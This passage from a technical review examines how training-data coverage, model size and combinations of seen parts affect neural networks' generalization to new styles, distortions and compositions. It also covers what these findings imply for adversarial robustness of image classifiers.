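Training on several styles might teach a network to ignore style, which would also help with a style it has never seen. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by leaving out one style at a time while keeping the size of the training set similar. CLIP trained almost entirely on photographs classified 19.5% of the test sketches correctly. Adding clip art, infographics, paintings and simple doodles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. When training also included sketches of the tested classes, accuracy was 44.3%.

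So training on other styles provided 10.6 of the 24.8 points between the lowest and highest results. The network did extrapolate to a new style, but only partially, and how well it did so depended on which styles were in training. Some added styles helped a lot, while others made little difference or did slight harm. Accuracy on the doodles, which come from the Quickdraw dataset, remained poor even after training on all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the network processed doodles with few of the internal features it used for other pictures.

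Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures became more robust as the styles became more varied, but CLIP did consistently better. The captions or the loss may therefore matter more than Fang and colleagues concluded, at least when training includes several styles.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

Corrupted photographs raise the same problem. ImageNet-C, a standard test, adds blur, noise, simulated weather and compression errors to ImageNet pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found LAION pictures with similar flaws. A network trained on web images may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included these corruptions.

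Their own test uses six distortions that the web is unlikely to contain. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another redraws it with bent vertical lines. The other four shift strips of the picture sideways, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with stickers, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. LAION is farther from these pictures (an FID of about 70) than from ImageNet-C (about 40). FID is the measure used in the scaling laws for the statistical distance between sets of pictures.

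Most of the 58 vision models that Li and colleagues tested did much worse on the new distortions than on ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence that the new test is less familiar, but a distortion can also be hard because it destroys information. They chose the strongest version of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing, which partly explains the low scores.

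The comparison with people avoids some of this problem. Nineteen people labelled 11,400 distorted pictures in a laboratory, choosing among 16 classes after seeing each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best people, so some networks can handle distortions that were probably rare or absent in their training. This is better evidence of extrapolation than a high score on ImageNet-C. But the models also differed in size, design and training, so the comparison doesn't show that the amount of data was the cause.

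### Data, size and curation in 36 networks

Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, which gives a rough idea of how much each factor contributes. The tests included random colour changes, two kinds of geometric masks, added objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. None of these tests adapts to the network, so they are closer to distribution shifts than to AutoAttack.

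Zimmerli and colleagues averaged the attack success rate over the six groups of tests. When they fitted each factor separately, this rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with ten times as much training data and by 13.4 points with ten times as many parameters. But larger networks usually also had more data, with a correlation of 0.59, so each separate fit includes some of the other factor's effect. Fitting both together gave

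$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46 \log_{10} D - 12.53 \log_{10} N$$

where $D$ is the number of training pictures and $N$ the number of parameters. The effect of ten times as much data is now less than half a point. The two fits imply that networks with ten times the data were on average about 1.6 times as large. That difference in size would account for 2.7 of the 3.2 points. According to the joint equation, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures would lower the success rate by only 2 points if the size of the network stayed the same.

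More data may still help, because the networks differ in design, training method and the source of their pictures, any of which could hide an effect of quantity. Among CLIP networks of the same design, those trained on more pictures were almost always more robust. Some of that gain may come from training on the kinds of pictures used in the tests, because large web collections contain renditions and corrupted pictures like those in two of the six groups of tests.

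The most robust network was DINOv2-G, which trained without labels on 142 million curated (carefully selected) pictures. Its attack success rate was 10.3%, while the joint equation predicts about 20% for a network of its size with that much data. Two versions of SigLIP, which trained on captioned pictures, came close but used about 155 times as many pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's success largely to curation. That is plausible, but DINOv2 also uses a different training method, and the comparison includes no network trained with that method on uncurated pictures.

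Size clearly mattered within the DINOv2 family. All four versions used the same pictures, and the larger ones were more robust.

### Why random sampling widens coverage slowly

Collecting more pictures from the same source does add new kinds of picture, but at a falling rate. A simple rule, the Good–Turing estimate, predicts how often this will happen. If $n$ pictures include $n_1$ kinds that occur exactly once, then

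$$P(\text{the next picture is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

This follows from shuffling the pictures and looking at the last one. It shows a kind missing from the others only if that kind occurs exactly once. The chance of this is $n_1/n$, where $n_1$ is the number of kinds that occur once among the $n$ pictures. The next picture from the same source is compared with $n$ pictures instead of $n-1$, so its chance of showing a new kind is almost the same.

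Suppose a source produces 10,000 kinds of picture. The second most common kind appears a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often as the first, and so on, so the most common kind makes up 61% of the pictures. The table shows the average results of random sampling from this source.

| Pictures collected | Kinds seen | Kinds seen exactly once | Chance that the next picture is of a new kind |
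|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 7 | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 137 | 68 | 0.68% |
| 1 million | 1,321 | 630 | 0.063% |
| 100 million | 8,290 | 1,867 | 0.0019% |

With a million training pictures, fewer than one picture in a thousand is of an unseen kind in a test drawn from the same source, so unseen kinds hardly matter. But the training data still lacks 87% of the kinds, so if a test contains every kind equally often, 87% of its pictures are of unseen kinds. The share of uncovered inputs, which sets the minimum error in the earlier decomposition, therefore depends on the test as well as on the training data.

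The estimate also does not cover kinds of pictures that the source never produces. If the source contains only photographs, the chance that the next picture is a sketch is zero, however many pictures someone collects. The photograph-only experiment in 2024 came close to this situation, and using fourteen times as many pictures did not close the gap on renditions.

Real pictures don't fall into a fixed number of separate kinds. A network may also handle an unseen kind if it resembles a familiar one, as CLIP did with sketches after the 2023 removal.

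### Choosing pictures for coverage

In this example, 10,000 pictures would cover every kind if someone could choose one of each, while a random sample of 100 million misses 17% of the kinds. Someone still has to collect the rare pictures before selecting them, but selection can greatly reduce the number of pictures that need labels or that the network has to process.

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, study this choice when there are $r$ equally common kinds and room for only $k$ examples. In a very large pool, a random selection covers on average

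$$r\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)^k\right)$$

kinds, while a selection that always looks for a missing kind covers $k$ of them, or all $r$ if $k$ is larger. With ten kinds and ten examples, this is 6.5 compared with 10.

Many selection methods give each example a fixed usefulness score and keep the highest-scoring ones. Bai and Zhi prove that, in their model, such methods do no better than random selection if their scores treat all kinds of examples alike. The problem is that an example's usefulness depends on what else is in the set. A photograph of an ostrich is very useful if the set has none, but much less so if it already contains a nearly identical one.

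Their experiments with pretrained image features support this. When only ten examples could be chosen from ten classes, two common scoring methods covered 6.0 and 6.7 classes on average, while a method that selected for coverage covered 9.7. When labels were available and matched the relevant kinds, taking the same number of examples from each class worked at least as well. Without labels, selecting for coverage raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

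In another experiment, Bai and Zhi selected CIFAR-100 pictures using only broad category labels and measured accuracy on the 100 detailed classes. Selecting for coverage within each broad category gave 41.9% accuracy. Selecting the most typical pictures from each broad category gave 24.0%, probably because typical pictures tend to be similar.

These advantages are largest when the budget is small. With ten equally common kinds, even 50 random examples would cover 9.9 of them on average, which leaves almost nothing to gain. Large web collections could still benefit because their kinds are far from equally common, but experiments with small selections don't show by how much.

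In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 100 million LAION pictures chosen for their similarity to six test sets, and the resulting network roughly matched one trained on 200 million. But they used the test pictures themselves to make the selection, so the same pictures may not be best for a shift that isn't known in advance. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP networks trained on filtered data classified pictures better than others, and that the vision transformers among them were more resistant to 3D-related corruptions such as motion blur. The filtering did not make the networks' confidence more accurate.

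Selecting data for coverage also requires features that separate the relevant kinds of images. Bai and Zhi's method failed on Waterbirds because the pretrained features did not clearly separate the combinations of bird and background. When a rare combination has features similar to those of a common one, the method does not prioritize it.

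## When do models handle combinations they never saw?

A training set can leave out many combinations without harm if a network can generalize to them from the parts it has seen. The common claim that neural networks can't extrapolate covers problems of very different difficulty. Suppose a training set contains only red squares, red circles and yellow squares. A yellow circle is a new combination of a known color and a known shape. An orange square has a color between two known ones, because orange lies between red and yellow in the spectrum. A blue square has a color outside the known range.

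Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested all three cases separately in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. Their networks did much worse on each case than on randomly chosen test pictures. Later experiments, which varied what the training data contained, had more mixed results.

### Between and beyond the known values

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models from scratch to draw simple shapes from descriptions. This is the reverse of classifying images, so the results may not carry over to classifiers. But the researchers knew exactly which values the training data contained, which is rarely possible with photographs. To test size, they trained on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels, then asked for radii in between, such as 12.5,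 and radii outside that range.

| Property | Values in training | Accuracy between training values | Accuracy outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | A central square 36 pixels wide | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of objects | 2 to 7 | – | 52.5% |

Accuracy was 100% on the training values and almost as high between them. Outside that range, the models succeeded only on values close to it. For example, they could usually draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels, but failed at 27 or more.

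Rotation is at most a partial exception. Four of the ten training runs handled every missing angle, but the task is partly one of filling a wide gap, because angles go round in a circle and the missing ones, between 315° and 45°, have trained angles on both sides. Three other runs, which differed only in their random seed, made errors of more than 30° near the middle of the gap, so the recipe is unreliable even here.

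When Sethi and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images of the same kind, with about the same number of training steps, accuracy outside the range didn't measurably improve for any of the four properties. The way the network received the requested value mattered much more. A simple linear encoding gave the 51.5% for size, while two encodings common in language models gave 7.1% and 9.9%. A network about 14 times as large did better on position and number but not on size or rotation. So how far a model can extrapolate isn't fixed, but these experiments don't show that more examples from inside a range let a network handle values far outside it.

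### When familiar parts are enough

New combinations are more promising, because the training data contain all the parts. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, define this condition precisely. Let $P$ be the distribution of training examples and $Q$ the distribution of test examples, and let $z_k$ be the $k$-th part of an example, such as its colour. The training data have compositional support if

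$$\operatorname{supp} P_{z_k} = \operatorname{supp} Q_{z_k} \quad \text{for every } k$$

The support, written supp, is the set of values that can occur. The equation requires each part to take the same values in training as in the test, though the combinations can differ. Training on red squares, red circles and yellow squares gives compositional support for a test that adds yellow circles, but not for one with orange or blue squares.

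Compositional support alone doesn't guarantee success. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that a network that fits the training data perfectly will get the new combinations right if some further conditions hold. The main one is that the network must produce each part separately and combine the parts by the same rule that produced the data. Training must also show each part in enough different settings to reveal all of it. For example, if one shape always hides the left half of another, more data of this kind won't reveal what the hidden half looks like. The remaining, more technical conditions are that the functions must be smooth and that the network must start with the correct version of each part for at least one example.

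The reason is simplest when the parts just add up. Suppose a picture $f(a, b)$ is the sum of one image that depends only on object $a$ and another that depends only on object $b$. Then three pictures determine a fourth:

$$f(a', b') = f(a', b) + f(a, b') - f(a, b)$$

Replacing $b$ with $b'$ changes the picture by the same amount whichever object is next to it, so a network that has seen the replacement next to $a$ can also make the same replacement next to $a'$.

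To test the theorem, the researchers trained networks to draw two shapes from a description. In the training pictures, one shape stayed almost fixed while the other varied. They scored the drawings with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect drawings and 0 for always drawing the average picture. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on familiar combinations but −0.50 over all combinations. A network that drew the shapes separately and then overlaid them scored 0.957 and 0.951. Both networks had the same training data, so the difference came from their design.

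When the researchers removed a band of positions from training, the second network made its errors exactly in that band. But a version that broke the rule about revealing every part still scored 0.979 over all combinations, so the conditions are stricter than necessary. The theorem gives no guarantee for ordinary image classifiers, which have no built-in rule for combining parts.

### Learning which parts are interchangeable

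A network without a built-in rule can still learn from the data that some parts are interchangeable. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, study this in a task with two steps:

$$t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$$

The network receives the three inputs and the final output $t$, but not the result of the first step. For example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two paints and $f_1$ gives the colour they make when mixed. The third input is a shape, and $f_2$ gives a code letter for that shape in the mixed colour. Red and blue make purple, and so do pink and navy.

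| Paints | Shape | Code | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | Square | K | Yes |
| Pink and navy | Square | K | Yes |
| Red and blue | Circle | M | Yes |
| Pink and navy | Circle | ? | No |
| Green and white | Circle | ? | No, and nor is this pair of paints |

Purple doesn't appear in the training data, but the network can learn that the two pairs of paints give the same code for a square. If it treats the pairs as interchangeable, it can replace pink and navy with red and blue in the fourth row and answer M. It can't do this in the last row, because nothing in the training data shows which pair is interchangeable with green and white.

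Chang and colleagues call this kind of swapping "pattern matching". They define a dataset's coverage as all the inputs that a chain of such swaps can connect to a training example. This is narrower than the meaning used so far. Their coverage principle is that a model that relies on pattern matching can be trusted only on inputs its training data covers in this sense.

One match may be a coincidence. If there are 50 possible codes, two pairs of paints that make different colours will share a code for a given shape about one time in 50. The definition therefore sets a minimum number of matches, $k$, for two parts to count as interchangeable. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model design, on randomly generated tables with 50 possible values. With 5,000 examples, one match was enough to connect every new combination of familiar steps to the training data. In practice, the models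 needed more evidence. Even with 10,000 examples, they learned combinations with few matches slowly, and their accuracy rose with the number of matches.

Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2%, which is chance level, however long training continued. No learner could have done better, because the tables were random and the entries in training gave no information about the missing ones. The result therefore doesn't show that networks can't extrapolate. Real tasks often have rules that a network could discover, and Chang and colleagues mention some of them. For instance, a network might learn that the order of the two paints never matters, and apply this to paints it has never seen mixed.

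They also prove how much data pattern matching needs. If each input has $n$ possible values, the number of training examples needed to cover every new combination of familiar steps grows roughly as

$$n^c, \qquad c = 2.5 - \frac{0.5}{k}$$

For $k = 2$ the exponent is 2.25, and the measured value was 2.26. Doubling the number of possible values therefore requires about 4.8 times as many examples. The number of possible inputs grows eightfold, so the share needed for training falls by about 40%. With 50 values, about 20,000 examples were enough, a third of the 61,000 combinations of familiar steps.

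The exponent was the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger model didn't make up for missing examples. Adding a third step raised the exponent to 2.58, and training the model to write down the intermediate results lowered it to 1.76.

Some tasks are harder because one part of the input affects the answer in more than one way. Suppose the code also depended directly on the second paint. Red and blue would then no longer be interchangeable with pink and navy, although both pairs still make purple. In a task like this, a model trained on 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations didn't answer reliably on the rest. Extremely long training eventually raised its accuracy to 96%, but it still had no single internal representation for purple.

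### How many combinations are enough?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied the same question in image classifiers by training ResNet-50 networks to identify two properties of a picture, such as the colour and identity of a digit. In one experiment, each property had three values, and each value appeared in only one combination in training. Even with four times as many pictures of those combinations, accuracy was 60–80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones.

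In an extreme case, every square is red, every circle is yellow and every triangle is blue, so a network can report both colour and shape correctly by looking only at colour. More pictures of the same three combinations can't expose this mistake.

Training on more combinations helped. When training included at least three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. These figures are somewhat inflated because Uselis and colleagues used the test results to choose which version of each network to keep.

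As training covered more combinations, the networks' internal features became closer to a simple sum, in which the features of a red triangle are those of red plus those of a triangle. The arithmetic for adding pictures then works for features too:

$$u_{\text{red triangle}} = u_{\text{red circle}} + u_{\text{green triangle}} - u_{\text{green circle}}$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough to get all the others right if the features add up exactly and are sufficiently independent. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that this kind of structure is also necessary. CLIP and DINOv2 only partly have this structure. With two combinations per value, their accuracy was above 90% for some properties but lower for others.

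Sethi and colleagues found that image generators needed to see each shape in more than two colours to draw new combinations reliably. With four shapes and eight colours, a model trained on 24 of the 32 combinations drew all the others correctly. For a fixed total number of pictures, covering more combinations helped, while more pictures of each combination gave no consistent benefit. In related experiments, accuracy on new combinations was about 40% when each shape appeared in two colours, and 100% when it appeared in six or more. But when the models had to combine shape with the number of objects, they drew only 10% of the shapes correctly even after training on three quarters of the combinations, mostly because the objects touched and merged.

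If a task has three or more parts, training can cover every pair of values without covering every full combination. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, tried this with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up one of four objects, place it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. Sixteen tasks are enough to include every pair. The table shows one way to choose them, with the button for each object and container:

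| | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 | Container 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 | Button 4 |
| Object 2 | Button 2 | Button 3 | Button 4 | Button 1 |
| Object 3 | Button 3 | Button 4 | Button 1 | Button 2 |
| Object 4 | Button 4 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |

The 16 training tasks include every object-container, object-button and container-button pair exactly once. After training on them, the robot succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks. Training on all 64 tasks, with the same total number of demonstrations, gave 78.6%. The share of tasks needed for training falls as the number of choices grows. With ten each of objects, containers and buttons, the same method would need 100 of the 1,000 tasks.

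Showing each part only once was not enough. When the robot trained on just four tasks, which covered every object, container and button, it succeeded on 0.4% of attempts at the others. One further demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised this to 54.7%. The robot had then seen every task, so the increase doesn't show that it could handle unseen combinations. But a robot trained from scratch on the same amount of data did much worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first robot had already learned the movements and mainly needed to learn which ones an unfamiliar instruction called for.

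Which pairs matter depends on the task. In another experiment, a robot had to put two objects in different containers, but the instructions named only the second container, so the robot had to use this later part of the instructions to place the first object correctly. With the number of training tasks held constant, covering more pairs of first object and second container improved success on new tasks, and the robot put both objects in the same container less often.

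These are simulations of a few short tasks, and Wang and colleagues expect longer tasks to need some combinations of three or more parts. They also trained on human demonstrations of nine of 27 tasks. Success rates were similar on trained and new tasks, at 11.7% and 13.0%, but too low to show much.

### New combinations with familiar results

A test can overstate how well a model handles new combinations if some of them give the same result as a combination in the training data. For example, painting a square red and then turning it gives the same picture as turning it and then painting it. A model that has learned one sequence can succeed on the other without having learned either step on its own.

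Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call this composition equivalence. They trained small language models to carry out sequences of operations on strings of letters, such as sorting them or keeping only the vowels. The models that learned only from final answers got almost none of the new sequences right when none had an equivalent in training, and roughly 80% right when all of them did.

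The same models scored exactly 0% in a version where each operation replaced letters using a random one-to-one table and no two sequences were equivalent. Unlike with the random tables of Chang and colleagues, the answers here could be worked out from the training data. For sequences of two operations, three trained sequences can determine a fourth, by the same reasoning as in the picture arithmetic but with replacements undone instead of images subtracted. Models that also learned from the intermediate results were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, so the failure depended on how the models were taught as well as on which combinations they saw.

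Pruthi and colleagues also varied module coverage, which is how closely each operation's positions and neighbours in training match those in the test. If sorting usually comes first in training but last in the test, coverage is poor even though training included every operation. Accuracy fell steadily as the positions differed more, including for models that learned from intermediate results.

Larger models also show signs of composition equivalence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the training set included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, but hardly at all when it didn't. This pattern changed little when the researchers replaced the function names with random text. The programs also differed in other ways, so equivalence may not explain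 the whole improvement.

### What changes when there is an attacker?

None of these experiments involves an attacker, so we can only infer that they apply to robust accuracy. They apply more directly to clean accuracy. If a classifier often fails on animals in unfamiliar settings, pictures that pair each animal with several backgrounds may help more than the same number of ordinary pictures. The robot results suggest that such a collection needn't include every combination of animal, background and lighting.

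High average accuracy on new combinations doesn't show that a model is robust, because an attacker can choose the worst combination. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time on each of 20 new backgrounds, and its errors on different backgrounds are independent. If an attacker can choose the background for each picture, accuracy falls to $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. The drop would be smaller if the errors were concentrated on the same pictures.

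A new attack may also introduce a new part, not just a new combination. If the training data never included fog, for example, they lack compositional support for a familiar picture with fog added. Robustness can still carry over, as in the mask experiments, where networks coped well with new shapes but less well with new colours. But more pictures alone may not be enough, just as more photographs didn't make up for the sketches and paintings missing from CLIP's training data.

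A stronger version of a familiar attack falls outside the range covered in training. Hou and Liu's networks kept some robustness beyond the limit they had trained on. But the experiments on new combinations give no reason to expect that training on more pictures attacked only at a weak limit would make a network as robust as training on the stronger attack does.
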